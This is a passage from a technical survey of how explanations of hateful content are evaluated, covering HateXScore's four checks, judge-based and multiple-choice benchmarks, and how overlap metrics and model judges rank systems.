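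Overlap metrics do badly when that is the task. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that text metrics often failed to register an added negation, a changed name or an antonym. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) measured the effect on summaries of film scripts. GPT-4o changed a few words in each sentence of the reference summaries to make them false. These are the scores out of 100, with ordinary summaries by GPT-4o mini for comparison:

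| | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Fact-checking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 100 | 100 | 95.4 |
| Reference with errors | 81.6 | 92.2 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o mini's summary | 12.7 | 60.0 | 81.1 |

ROUGE-L and BERTScore both score the falsified reference far above the mostly accurate summary. The fact-checking score, which uses a language model to compare a summary's claims with the story, scores the mostly accurate summary higher. This score is the study's own method, and it correlates only moderately with human ratings of accuracy. Its Spearman correlation was 0.43 on short stories and 0.47 on books, compared with 0.31 and −0.18 for ROUGE-L.

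Model judges are not always good at this either. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing numbers of factual errors to answers and measured how closely each evaluator's scores tracked the number of errors. A perfect linear response would give a Pearson correlation of −1. A judge using the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached −0.63, and judges of this type generally did worse than the other methods tested. These judges had reference answers, which a judge of explanations may not have.

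## HateXScore: checking the parts of an explanation separately

A single score for a whole explanation can hide a false statement, as the tests with planted errors showed. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) instead averages the results of four narrow checks. The rubrics for memes also split the score, but a model judge applied them. In HateXScore, a program runs every check without a judge or a reference explanation. It needs the post, the explanation, a list of protected groups and access to the model that wrote the explanation.

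### The four checks

The hate-type check (HTC) is 1 if the explanation contains a conclusion such as "text is hateful" or "text is non-hateful", and 0 otherwise.

Quotation faithfulness (QF) tests whether the words that an explanation quotes affected the model's prediction. The program finds the words that the explanation shares with the post, blanks them out in the post, and runs the model again. If p is the model's probability that the original post is hateful and p′ is its probability for the masked post, then:

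QF = |p − p′| if the model's verdict is "hateful"

QF = 1 − |p − p′| if the verdict is "non-hateful"

QF = 0 if the explanation quotes nothing or quotes the whole post

Target-group identification (TGI) is 1 if any one to three consecutive words in the explanation match an entry in the list of protected groups. For hateful posts, the program also looks for grammatical signs that the explanation connects the group with the hateful content. Hu and Lee used a United Nations list by default, but users can choose Meta's, YouTube's or Twitter's list instead, or supply their own.

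The consistency check (CC) combines two of these results, with a threshold that Hu and Lee set at 0.3:

CC = 1 if the verdict is "hateful", QF ≥ 0.3 and TGI = 1

CC = 1 if the verdict is "non-hateful", QF < 0.3 and TGI = 0

CC = 0 in all other cases

The final score is the plain average:

HateXScore = (HTC + QF + TGI + CC) ÷ 4

### A worked example

Take the invented post "women drivers ruin every road in this town", which a model calls hateful with a probability of 0.92. Here are three possible explanations:

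- Explanation A: "The post says 'women drivers ruin every road', which presents women as bad drivers. The text is hateful."
- Explanation B: "The post says 'women drivers ruin every road', which calls for violence against women. The text is hateful."
- Explanation C: "The post treats women as incompetent behind the wheel. The text is hateful."

A and B quote the same five words. Masking them leaves only "in this town". If the probability then falls to 0.12, QF is 0.92 − 0.12, or 0.80. C shares only the word "women" with the post. If masking it lowers the probability to 0.72, QF is 0.20, which is below the threshold, so C also fails the consistency check.

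| | HTC | QF | TGI | CC | HateXScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| B | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| C | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |

B claims the post calls for violence when it doesn't, yet it scores the same as A because no check tests what the explanation claims about the quoted words. C is right but scores far lower because it paraphrases. The formula for TGI doesn't compare the named group with the post either, so an explanation that named the wrong group could pass if that group was on the list.

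Hu and Lee tested the score by editing explanations. One post insulted members of the Ku Klux Klan as white trash and called the Klan despicable. The original explanation scored 1.0. The score fell to 0.5 when they either replaced the quoted phrase with an irrelevant one or removed the mention of white people, so it responds when a required part is missing. But neither edit kept the parts while changing the meaning, as B does. The original explanation is also doubtful, because it presents the post as hate speech against white people, while the dataset labels the post non-hateful.

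### Scores for seven models

Hu and Lee ran the checks on almost 16,000 posts from six datasets. Four are in English: HateXplain, Latent Hatred, HASOC and HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. ToxiCN is in Chinese and KOLD in Korean. Seven models received a definition of hate speech and wrote an explanation followed by a verdict. These are the results for Latent Hatred, where every model scored 1.000 on HTC:

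| | QF | TGI | CC | HateXScore | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.677 | 0.776 | 0.861 | 0.829 | 0.723 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.572 | 0.836 | 0.780 | 0.797 | 0.587 |
| Llama 8B | 0.529 | 0.775 | 0.809 | 0.778 | 0.649 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.485 | 0.819 | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.473 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.443 | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.725 | 0.485 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.275 | 0.781 | 0.410 | 0.617 | 0.433 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.216 | 0.726 | 0.316 | 0.565 | 0.403 |

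GPT-4o had the highest total on all six datasets, from 0.829 here to 0.942 on KOLD. Larger models didn't always score higher, since the 9B version of Gemma beat the 27B version on five of the six.

QF alone gives the same ranking as the full score on both Latent Hatred and HateCheck. Because the prompt asks for a conclusion, HTC never falls below 0.995 on the English datasets, so it adds nothing there. It is more informative in Korean, where Llama stated a recognisable conclusion in only 47% of cases.

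An explanation can get a high HateXScore even if the model's verdict is wrong. On HASOC, GPT-4o had the highest score (0.832) and the lowest accuracy (0.562) of the seven models. Hu and Lee designed the score this way to measure how well a model justifies its own prediction, so it can't replace accuracy.

### Counting the same failure twice

Hu and Lee call CC a diagnostic indicator, not an independent contribution to quality, yet it makes up a quarter of the score. For a hateful verdict, CC depends only on QF and TGI. An explanation whose only fault is leaving out the target group therefore loses 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the omission lowers both TGI and CC.

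The check also splits the scores into two clusters. If a hateful verdict comes with a stated conclusion and passes CC, its score is at least (1 + 0.3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4, or 0.825. If it fails, the score is below 0.575. Raising QF from 0.29 to 0.30 can therefore lift the total by about 0.25. An average of 0.7 for a system reflects a mixture of passes and failures, and probably doesn't describe a typical explanation. Hu and Lee also publish separate results for QF and TGI, which are more useful than the total.

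Non-hateful verdicts have a bigger problem, because the printed formulas contradict each other. A good explanation of a harmless post should quote words whose removal makes no difference, which gives a QF near 1, but CC requires a QF below 0.3. If such an explanation names no protected group, it scores about 0.5, while an explanation of a hateful post can reach 1.

The published results can't have come from these formulas. When Hu and Lee added two worked examples to the prompt in an additional test, GPT-4o's accuracy and F1 on HASOC imply that it called only about 2% of the posts hateful. Its CC was 0.996, so by the printed rule almost none of its explanations could have named a protected group, but its TGI of 0.851 is too high for that. The program presumably treats non-hateful verdicts differently, and anyone who implements the printed formulas will get different numbers.

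A similar mismatch appears in one of the paper's main examples, a three-word post urging hatred of white people. The explanation quotes all three words, so QF should be 0, but Hu and Lee report a QF of 1 and a perfect total.

Even with corrected formulas, a model could raise its average QF by calling more posts harmless. Masking a few words in a post that looks harmless will rarely change the prediction, so QF stays high whichever words the explanation quotes. GPT-4o's QF was 0.850 on HASOC, where it called few posts hateful, compared with 0.677 on both HateXplain and Latent Hatred. Reporting QF separately for hateful and non-hateful verdicts would remove this effect.

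### What masking measures

Masking provides some evidence of faithfulness, which comparison with a human reference can't. If removing the quoted words changes the prediction, those words mattered to the model, but not necessarily for the reason given. The classifier in the earlier example reacted only to the word "immigrants". Masking that word would change its prediction and produce a high QF, even though the explanation was unfaithful.

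A low QF can also be misleading. If a post contains two insults and the explanation quotes one, the other may keep the probability high after the quoted one is masked. Masking can also leave a post ungrammatical or meaningless, and a model may react to that. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) object to tests that alter the input for this reason in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*. Implicit hate is even harder to test this way, because the harm may not lie in any particular phrase.

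None of this measures how useful an explanation is to a reader. Two models could write the same sentence about the same post and get different QF scores because their probabilities changed by different amounts, even though a moderator would find both explanations equally helpful.

### The human study

Three experts with experience in hate speech moderation checked 600 GPT-4o explanations of content from HateXplain, Latent Hatred and ToxiCN. Half of the explanations were for hateful content. The experts judged whether each explanation quoted relevant text that influenced the prediction, and whether it identified the correct target group. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.758 for quotation and 0.731 for the group. Hu and Lee then converted the program's QF scores to yes or no at the 0.3 threshold and added the program as a fourth rater. Kappa rose slightly, to 0.783 for quotation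 and 0.746 for the group.

Those figures include the experts' agreement with each other, since three of the six pairs among the four raters are pairs of experts. If the correction for chance stayed about the same, the program's agreement with the experts was about 0.81 on quotation and 0.76 on the group. That is slightly higher than the experts' agreement with each other, and much higher than the overlap metrics' agreement with human ratings of single explanations, though the questions here were far narrower.

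This agreement shows that the words people found important usually affected the prediction, at least for this model. But it doesn't validate QF as a measure of faithfulness, because human ratings can only measure plausibility. The study also can't show how often explanations like B occur, because nobody rated whether the explanations described the harm correctly.

The experts also gave their own verdict on each post. When GPT-4o's label differed from the dataset's, they agreed with GPT-4o in 74.8% of cases if its explanation scored above 0.5, and with the dataset in 77.3% if it scored 0.5 or less. Hu and Lee conclude that a high score can help to find doubtful labels, which is a sensible use because a person would then review the post. But the experts had read the explanation before they gave their verdict, and GPT-3's arguments had swayed crowdworkers in a similar situation, so some of the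 agreement may be due to persuasion. Asking other experts to label the same posts without explanations would have settled this.

### Does the explanation support the label?

A model judge can also check only whether an explanation supports its label. Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025), in *SMARTER*, trained two small open models, a T5 and a Llama, to classify posts and explain the result. GPT-4o mini then judged whether each explanation supported the predicted label, contradicted it or did neither, with a fourth option for missing text. Between 96.4% and 99.6% of explanations supported their label, depending on the model, training method and dataset. A second check compared the supporting explanations with the label's official definition, and at least 96% passed.

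One of the researchers labelled 150 random samples and agreed with GPT-4o mini on the first check with a kappa of 0.92. That is excellent agreement, but it probably depends on a handful of cases, because only about 2% of all explanations failed the check. For example, kappa would be 0.92 if GPT-4o mini had flagged seven explanations and the researcher had flagged six of those seven.

The judge never receives the post, so it would accept explanation B above, because a call for violence against women supports the label "hateful". Nghiem and colleagues' training method shows how easily a false explanation can support its label. They asked the models to explain why a post deserved each wrong label, then used those explanations as examples of what not to write.

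The check catches explanations that don support their own labels. Some of Llama's explanations described offensive content and then concluded that the post was normal. Some of T5's began with one label and rejected it at the end. When the models had to choose among six kinds of implicit hate, they sometimes justified one category with the definition of another. A platform could easily hold back such explanations before a user reads them.

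People don't necessarily prefer the model whose explanations support its labels more often. On HateXplain, 99.2% of T5's explanations supported their label, compared with 97.5% of Llama's. Crowdworkers compared explanations from less-trained versions of the two models. They preferred Llama's for 73 of 98 normal posts and had no clear preference on offensive or hateful posts.

### Asking a model to defend its reasons

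Mothilal and colleagues test whether a model stands by its own explanation. They treat an explanation as an argument, with a verdict and a list of reasons, and question the model in three stages:

- The model says whether a text is toxic and lists its reasons.
- The model receives the text and the full list, and says whether any further reason is needed.
- If the verdict was "toxic", the model receives one reason at a time and says whether it needs more. If the verdict was "non-toxic", it receives the list with one reason missing.

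The last stage assumes that toxic and non-toxic verdicts need different support. One violation is enough to make a text toxic, so each reason for a toxic verdict should be sufficient on its own. A text is non-toxic only if it has no violation of any kind, so every reason for a non-toxic verdict should be necessary.

Six scores combine the content of the answers with the model's confidence, which Mothilal and colleagues calculate from the probabilities of the words it wrote. The score for whether a single reason suffices is

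RS = w × C × (1 − I)

where C is the model's confidence in its answer, and w is 1 if it says the reason is enough, 0.5 if it is doubtful and 0.1 if it says no. I is high when the model goes on to add further reasons that are confident and different from the original ones. If a model says with a confidence of 0.6 that one reason is enough, then adds reasons with an I of 0.4, its score is 1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. That is about the average for the eight-billion-parameter Llama, which often contradicted itself in this way.

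The researchers tested three Llama models and one Mistral model on 1,024 texts from each of five datasets. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, rated its full list of reasons sufficient in 89% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset and on whether the question was about the text itself or outside information. It rated a single reason sufficient in only 8% to 30% of cases.

That result may come from how the test was set up rather than from poor reasoning. The first prompt asked for reasons that were "non-redundant and jointly sufficient", so a model could correctly split one argument into parts that are sufficient only together, such as "the post is about women drivers" and "the post says they ruin the roads". If the model then labels one of those parts insufficient on its own, it loses points for a correct answer.

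The smaller models' scores partly measure whether the models understood the question. In the same test, the smallest Llama gave irrelevant answers in 60% to 75% of cases and the Mistral model in 51% to 61%, often just repeating that the text was toxic. The Mistral model scored best on whether every reason is necessary, but mainly because it asked for more reasons regardless of its verdict.

Mothilal and colleagues did not compare their scores with human ratings. They checked that the scores fell when they moved reasons from one text to another, but they also halved the confidence of the moved reasons, which lowers the scores whether or not the reasons fit. The method needs word probabilities, so it doesn't work with models that don't provide them. It also doesn't compare the model's verdict with a correct one, so a model can score well if it misreads a post and gives reasons consistent with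 that misreading.

### Multiple-choice questions

*HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't need to score free text. It has three questions for each of 1,379 harmful videos, or 4,137 in all. The first asks what can be seen or heard, the second asks what the clip communicates, and the third requires knowledge from outside the clip, such as what a gesture means in a particular community. A model drafted the questions and people reviewed them, substantially rewriting 44% of those they kept.

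Nineteen models answered from 12 frames per video and a transcript. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best and worst of them and for four trained annotators:

| | Seen or heard | Meaning of the clip | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 98.9 | 97.5 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 84.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 73.3 | 63.7 | 48.1 |
| Random choice | 24.9 | 24.9 | 25.1 |

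As with memes, the models described the content better than they interpreted it. Here, though, each answer is right or wrong, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. A developer can also tell whether a model failed to notice something or failed to understand it. The annotators knew the benchmark's rules, so their scores are probably higher than an ordinary viewer's would be.

Choosing the right answer is easier than writing it. Someone who would never have thought of a gesture's hidden meaning may recognise it among four options, or find it by ruling out the other three. A model may also learn what correct options tend to look like. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on questions about 965 other videos, its score on the third question rose from 48.1 to 64.8, almost level with Gemini's. It is unlikely to have learned that much about culture and history from so few videos.

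Like HatReD, the benchmark has only harmful content, so it can't measure false alarms. It also can't show whether a model would add a false accusation to an otherwise correct explanation, because the model doesn't write an explanation. Wu and colleagues describe a free-text version that would test for such accusations. An answer would pass only if it reached the reference's conclusion and added no contradictory, invented or much more serious claim. They consider model judges too easily influenced by style, so they left this version out of their main comparison and give no scores for it.

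## Ranking systems when single scores are unreliable

A score that is often wrong about single explanations may still be good enough for finding which system explains best, because averaging over many explanations can cancel out its mistakes. In the expert survey, BERTScore's ranking of about 14 systems had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' ranking, although its correlations for single explanations in other studies were below 0.40.

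Few other studies of harmful content have compared so many systems with human ratings, so the best further evidence comes from related tasks: replying to hate speech, general tasks in Arabic, answering questions on Reddit, and labelling posts as hateful. None of these tasks is explaining why content is harmful, but they show which mistakes averaging removes. Mistakes that affect all systems alike do little harm to a ranking, but scoring more texts does not remove mistakes that favour one system's style.

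### Contests between replies to hate speech

A counter-narrative is a reply that argues against a hateful post. Like an explanation, it can be good in many ways, so a single reference is a poor guide to its quality. *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2024) compared nine sources of such replies. These were four language models of about seven billion parameters, each with and without fine-tuning, and the human-written replies in the datasets.

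JudgeLM, a model trained on GPT-4's verdicts, compared every pair of sources' replies to each post, which made 36 comparisons per post. For each comparison, it read the post and scored both replies from 1 to 10. A win earned one point and a tie half a point. Three people also judged the comparisons for 20 posts, 720 in all. They overlapped on 288 of these, with an average agreement (kappa) of 0.42 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other.

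JudgeLM's ranking of the nine sources had a reported Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.50 for BERTScore and no higher for BLEU or ROUGE-L. The table shows each source's share of all the points, which would be 22.2% for a source that won every contest.

| Source of replies | People | JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 18.0 | 20.2 |
| Human writers | 17.6 | 9.0 |
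| Mistral-Instruct | 14.8 | 16.1 |
| Zephyr, fine-tuned | 11.6 | 13.3 |
| Mistral | 10.8 | 9.1 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct, fine-tuned | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7.3 | 11.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat, fine-tuned | 3.4 | 4.1 |

JudgeLM's Spearman correlation of 0.88 is probably too high. The paper lists the human writers third in JudgeLM's ranking, but their score is only the sixth highest. The score seems to be right, because the column adds up to 100 with it and gives the Pearson correlation of 0.73 that the paper reports. Moving the human writers to sixth place lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.70. With only nine sources, even the gap between 0.70 and BERTScore's 0.50 could easily be chance.

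JudgeLM and the human raters put seven of the nine sources in the same order. Of the other two, JudgeLM ranked the human writers lower than the raters did and Llama 2 Chat higher. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that JudgeLM gives higher scores to long, detailed replies, while the raters preferred the human writers' short, direct ones. The raters also had instructions to penalise false information, which JudgeLM can't reliably detect. Llama 2 Chat often began by apologising that it could not promote hate speech, and this seems to have raised its JudgeLM scores. If all nine sources had apologised equally often, this effect would not have changed the ranking.

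The human ranking is uncertain too. In a separate test, two annotators rated replies to ten posts for overall quality. Llama 2 Chat ranked fourth and Mistral last on their average ratings, but eighth and fifth in the contests. The two human rankings have a correlation of about 0.61, so there is little reason to expect a judge to match either one perfectly.

### Judges that favour or penalise one system

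Alali and colleagues point out that the ranking result doesn't extend to single replies. In their tests, two models agreed closely with each other on which of two replies was more coherent (kappa of 0.76), but neither model's kappa with the experts was above 0.21.

Jones, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models*, found much better agreement on single replies. Their replies came from DialoGPT, a small model fine-tuned on human-written counter-narratives, and from the chatbots ChatGPT and Vicuna. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test rated each reply from 1 to 5 for specificity, opposition to the post, relatedness, toxicity and fluency. The average of these ratings had the following Spearman correlations with the automatic scores:

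| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Vicuna as judge | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.71 |
| ChatGPT as judge | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | −0.09 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.11 |
| BLEU-4 | −0.19 |

These figures pool the replies of all three systems, so they mix differences between systems with differences between replies. The overlap metrics did relatively better on DialoGPT's replies alone. DialoGPT had learned to write like the references, which probably raised its overlap scores even though its replies were often incoherent. An overlap metric would then rank DialoGPT too high relative to the chatbots, just as the template in the expert survey favoured fine-tuned models.

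The model judges had the same kind of weakness. ChatGPT and Vicuna often misunderstood DialoGPT's clumsy replies. GPT-4 handled those replies but underrated Vicuna's, possibly because it gives lower scores to text unlike its own. Jones and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Whatever the cause, a ranking based on GPT-4's scores would place Vicuna too low, and grading more replies wouldn't correct this.

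JudgeLM's rankings also differed from people's preferences on Chinese text. *PANDA* (Bennie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a program to generate many replies to each post, search for those with high JudgeLM scores, and keep the best four. Annotators chose their favourite of the four and could edit it. JudgeLM then ranked the replies, and the replies annotators chose had an average rank significantly worse than 1.5.

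That test is weak because it shows only that JudgeLM's disagreements with people weren't rare. A judge that ranked four replies at random would give the reply people chose an average rank of 2.5, or 3 if the edited version counted as a fifth reply. The printed example is more informative. The post mocked a Russian woman who taught English in China, partly for dating Black men. The human reply said that someone's choice of partner is no reason to criticise them. JudgeLM preferred a reply that praised the teacher's hard work and her community activities, which the post hadn't mentioned.

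The search probably made the problem worse. A program that keeps the highest-scoring replies also keeps those the judge overrates, so the judge's mistakes accumulate in the text it keeps. The same could happen to a developer who trains a system to write explanations that a particular judge scores highly. A later ranking by that judge would favour the system for having learned the judge's mistakes.

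### BALSAM: short answers and long ones

The length of systems' answers can change their ranking even when the correct answer is a single word. *BALSAM* (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 language models on Arabic tasks such as answering questions, summarising and translating. It first scored translation with BLEU and everything else with a version of ROUGE-L. On these scores, SILMA, a nine-billion-parameter model, tied for first place with another Arabic model, far ahead of the much larger DeepSeek V3.

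This looked wrong, so they had three people rate every model's answers to 254 questions from 0 to 3. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate answers to the whole test set on the same scale, after showing it each question and its correct answer. Here are the places of some of the models, leaving out translation and one model that didn't finish all the tasks:

| Model | ROUGE | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
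| SILMA | 1 | 18 | 17 |
| Nuha | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Jais | 3 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 5 (tied) | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 (tied) | 2 (tied) | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| DBRX | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Across all 21 models, the published average scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.24 with people's ranking for ROUGE and 0.89 for the language model judge. ROUGE scores were still lowest for the two worst models, so ROUGE could detect a very large difference in quality.

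The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, may have favoured a model from its own family. It ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash second, while people ranked that model seventh. But the evidence of favouritism is weak, because the judge moved one of the Qwen models up even more, from fifteenth in the human ranking to eighth, and people had rated only a small sample of the questions.

ROUGE was misleading mainly because SILMA gave short answers and most other models gave longer ones. When the correct answer was "Paris", SILMA wrote only that word, which scores a ROUGE-1 F1 of 1. A correct 25-word answer that mentions Paris once scores 0.08. BLEU can give even the perfect one-word answer a zero, as it can with one-word target groups in Latent Hatred.

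Al-Matham and colleagues then asked Gemini to extract the answer from each model's output before they computed the scores. Both outputs in the example become "Paris" and get the same score, so the models' different habits no longer matter. These are the Pearson correlations with the human ratings before and after extraction:

| | ROUGE | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.34, 0.81 | 0.32, 0.49 | 0.41, 0.85 |
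| Translation | 0.51, 0.81 | 0.48, 0.75 | 0.39, 0.83 |
| Summarising | −0.39, −0.75 | −0.19, −0.68 | 0.09, −0.60 |
| Average of 13 categories | 0.11, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.18, 0.35 |

The judge averaged 0.92. Extraction made the other scores worse for summaries, possibly because Gemini had to remove unrelated text and, if there were several answers, keep only the first. This instruction works for the name of a city, but an entire summary is the answer, so Gemini may have cut parts that belonged there.

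An explanation of a hateful post falls between the two. A program could extract the target group and the implied statement and compare them with a short reference from Latent Hatred. The metric would then not penalise a system for adding background. But it would also miss any false accusation elsewhere in the explanation, so it could not be the only check.

Other errors in the Arabic test probably affected the ranking less. Arabic attaches "the" to the noun, so an overlap metric treats "book" and "the book" as different words. This lowers scores, but presumably by a similar amount for most models.

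### RECOM: real answers and random ones

Unlike the BALSAM questions, most questions on Reddit's AskReddit forum, such as what to rename the Earth, have no correct answer. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five open models with seven to ten billion parameters answer 11,528 of these questions in under 50 words. They compared each answer with all the direct replies people had posted, then repeated the comparison after replacing each answer with one the same model had written for a different question.

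The overlap metrics passed this test on average. BLEU-1 was between 21.09% and 22.63% for real answers and averaged 16.56% for the mismatched ones. The highest and lowest of the five models were only about 1.5 points apart. With so many questions, chance can't explain that difference, but the gap could reflect something other than quality.

The order also changed with the variant. Falcon led on BLEU-1 and Qwen on BLEU-4, although these two took the top two places on every BLEU and ROUGE score in the main comparison, and Granite was always last. A much larger change appears in the appendix. The main comparison uses the best match among the human replies, and the appendix also gives the average over all replies. The table shows both for ROUGE-1, in percent:

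| Model | Words per answer | Best match | Average | Average, mismatched | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 15.1 | 25.1 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 11.9 | 23.7 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama | 32.8 | 23.4 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Mistral | 27.3 | 23.3 | 8.3 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Granite | 32.4 | 22.2 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Falcon and Qwen drop from the top two places to the bottom two when answers are scored by their average match with the replies instead of their best match. The same happens with BLEU-1. Latent Hatred got the same ranking with either method, but it compared two similar models trained on the same data. Falcon and Qwen wrote much shorter answers than the other systems. A short answer can closely match one short reply, while a long answer shares a few common words with many replies.

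Subtracting each model's score on the mismatched answers removes some of this effect. Those answers have the same lengths as the real ones, so models that write longer answers score higher on them too. After the subtraction, Falcon and Qwen rank first again (last column). The remaining differences are tiny, and nobody knows whether this order is right, because no people rated the answers.

### How the other RECOM scores fared

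Krishnappa and colleagues measured each gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Cosine similarity between vectors for whole texts was best at telling real answers from mismatched ones, with a d of about 2. Real answers scored between 28.6% and 29.2% and mismatched ones 4.7%, but the measure barely separated the five models, with a d below 0.1.

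BERTScore precision ranked the models almost exactly from the shortest answers to the longest. It separated Qwen from Llama with a d of 0.63, but after the researchers statistically removed the effect of length, the largest gap between any two models fell to 0.09. Raw BERTScore F1 stayed in its usual narrow range, at 85.3% to 86.6% for real answers and about 84.3% for mismatched ones.

MoverScore, which measures how far the word vectors of one text would have to move to match those of another, kept most of its separation after the correction for length (0.34, down from 0.37). A model that checks whether one text logically supports another found support in only 1.9% to 3.6% of comparisons for real answers, compared with 0.5% for mismatched ones. The rate of contradictions it found was not useful, because the answers from two of the five models contradicted the human replies no more often than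 mismatched answers did.

Three model judges also rated answers to 1,000 of the questions from 1 to 5. For relevance, they gave real answers averages of 4.07 to 4.59 and mismatched ones about 1.2. The judges agreed closely (alpha = 0.90), but half the answers they rated were mismatched, and any competent reader would give those a 1. They gave the five models similar scores for how well the answers reflected the human replies. Their relevance scores differed more between models, but were higher for the models with longer answers, whereas BERTScore gave higher scores to those with shorter answers.

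Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that no score they tested both recognises relevant answers and ranks systems well. They acknowledge that their data are also consistent with the five models being about equally good, in which case a score that can't separate them is correct. It is clearer that BERTScore and the model judges can produce opposite rankings from the same answers, mostly because answer length affects them differently.

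### Hate speech labels that single posts don't support

For single labels, agreement can be far worse than in any of these comparisons. Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, asked three small models whether posts were hate speech, allowing only a yes or no and giving no definition. The posts came from HateXplain, another English dataset called Measuring Hate Speech, and a Spanish one called DETESTS. The table shows agreement on single posts, measured by Cohen's kappa. The first row compares each human annotator with the other two, and the others compare models with the human majority:

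| | DETESTS | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Majority of the three models | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

A majority vote lost most of the information in Nemo's labels, because the two models that did little better than chance could outvote it. Piot and colleagues also tried a measure that accepts some disagreement among people as legitimate, and the models still fell short.

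They then ranked a set of hate speech detectors twice, first by how well the detectors' output matched the human labels and then by how well it matched the models' labels. They report that the two rankings were similar, and suggest that models could help compare detectors even though they can't replace human annotators.

This is possible even with poor labels. Suppose a detector is right about a share a of posts and the model's labels are right about a share q. If the two make their mistakes independently, the detector will match the model's labels on this share of posts:

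Measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If labels are right 70% of the time, detectors with true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 have measured accuracies of 0.66 and 0.62. Both scores are much too low, and the gap shrinks from ten points to four, but the ranking is still correct. If labels were no better than a coin toss, every detector would score 0.50. Labels with a kappa near zero are nearly as unreliable, so ranking detectors correctly with them would require a very large number of posts or very large differences between detectors.

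The ranking can be wrong if the labelling model and a detector tend to make the same mistakes. Both may flag any post that contains a slur, including posts that quote it to object. In the extreme case, the labels would be wrong on every post that the weaker detector gets wrong. That detector's measured accuracy would then rise from 0.62 to 0.90, placing it well above the better detector, at 0.66. The labels' overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it would still be 70%.

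### When errors cancel

Explanations on a rating scale follow the same logic. Let q now stand for a system's true average quality and b for the judge's average error on that system. For two systems X and Y:

Measured gap = (q_X − q_Y) + (b_X − b_Y) + random error

Random error in the gap between two systems' average scores shrinks as researchers score more explanations. If the judge's error on a single explanation typically varies by one point on a five-point scale, the random error in the gap is about 0.14 points with 100 explanations per system and 0.03 with 2,000. An error that is the same for both systems cancels out, so a judge that underrates every explanation by half a point can still rank the systems correctly.

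If a judge's scoring errors differ between two systems, that difference remains in the measured gap between them. Suppose X deserves 3.6 and Y deserves 3.4, but the judge gives Y an extra 0.3 because Y's explanations are longer. Y then scores 3.7 and appears better by 0.1. With 100 explanations, the result would look like a tie, and with 2,000 it would look like a significant win for Y.

Researchers can check whether a judge overrates or underrates particular systems by having people rate some explanations from every system and comparing the judge's average error on each. With the same spread of errors, about 90 explanations per system would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3, and researchers could use the same ratings to correct the judge's scores numerically. A correlation pooled over all systems can't replace this check, because it can be high even when the judge underrates one of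 them, as GPT-4 did with Vicuna.

This check is possible in one of the meme studies, the test of ProKDA. GPT-4o mini scored soundness higher than the students did, by an amount that varied by at most 0.15 points between the three systems. The students' averages for the untrained model and ProKDA were 1.53 points apart, so this variation could not have changed which of the two came first. The check isn't possible for the eight systems in *ExPO-HM* that people didn't rate, and a slight preference for one system's style could have decided their order.

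## Controlled tests of bias and consistency in model judges

Comparing a model judge with human raters can show that it favours one system, but rarely shows why. A controlled test can isolate the cause. Researchers change something that shouldn't affect an answer's quality, such as its position in a pair, and count how often the judge changes its verdict. This takes few or no human ratings, so they can test many judges cheaply. Most of these tests use chatbot answers, summaries or maths problems. In the few on harmful content, the judge decides whether an answer is dangerous, not whether an explanation of harm is good, so the effects could be larger or smaller for explanations.

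### Changed verdicts and repeated runs

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six judges for 12 biases. In most tests, the judge chose the better of two answers. It gave a first verdict, a second verdict on the same unchanged pair, and a third after the researchers had made one change, such as adding an invented book citation to the worse answer. They then computed two rates:

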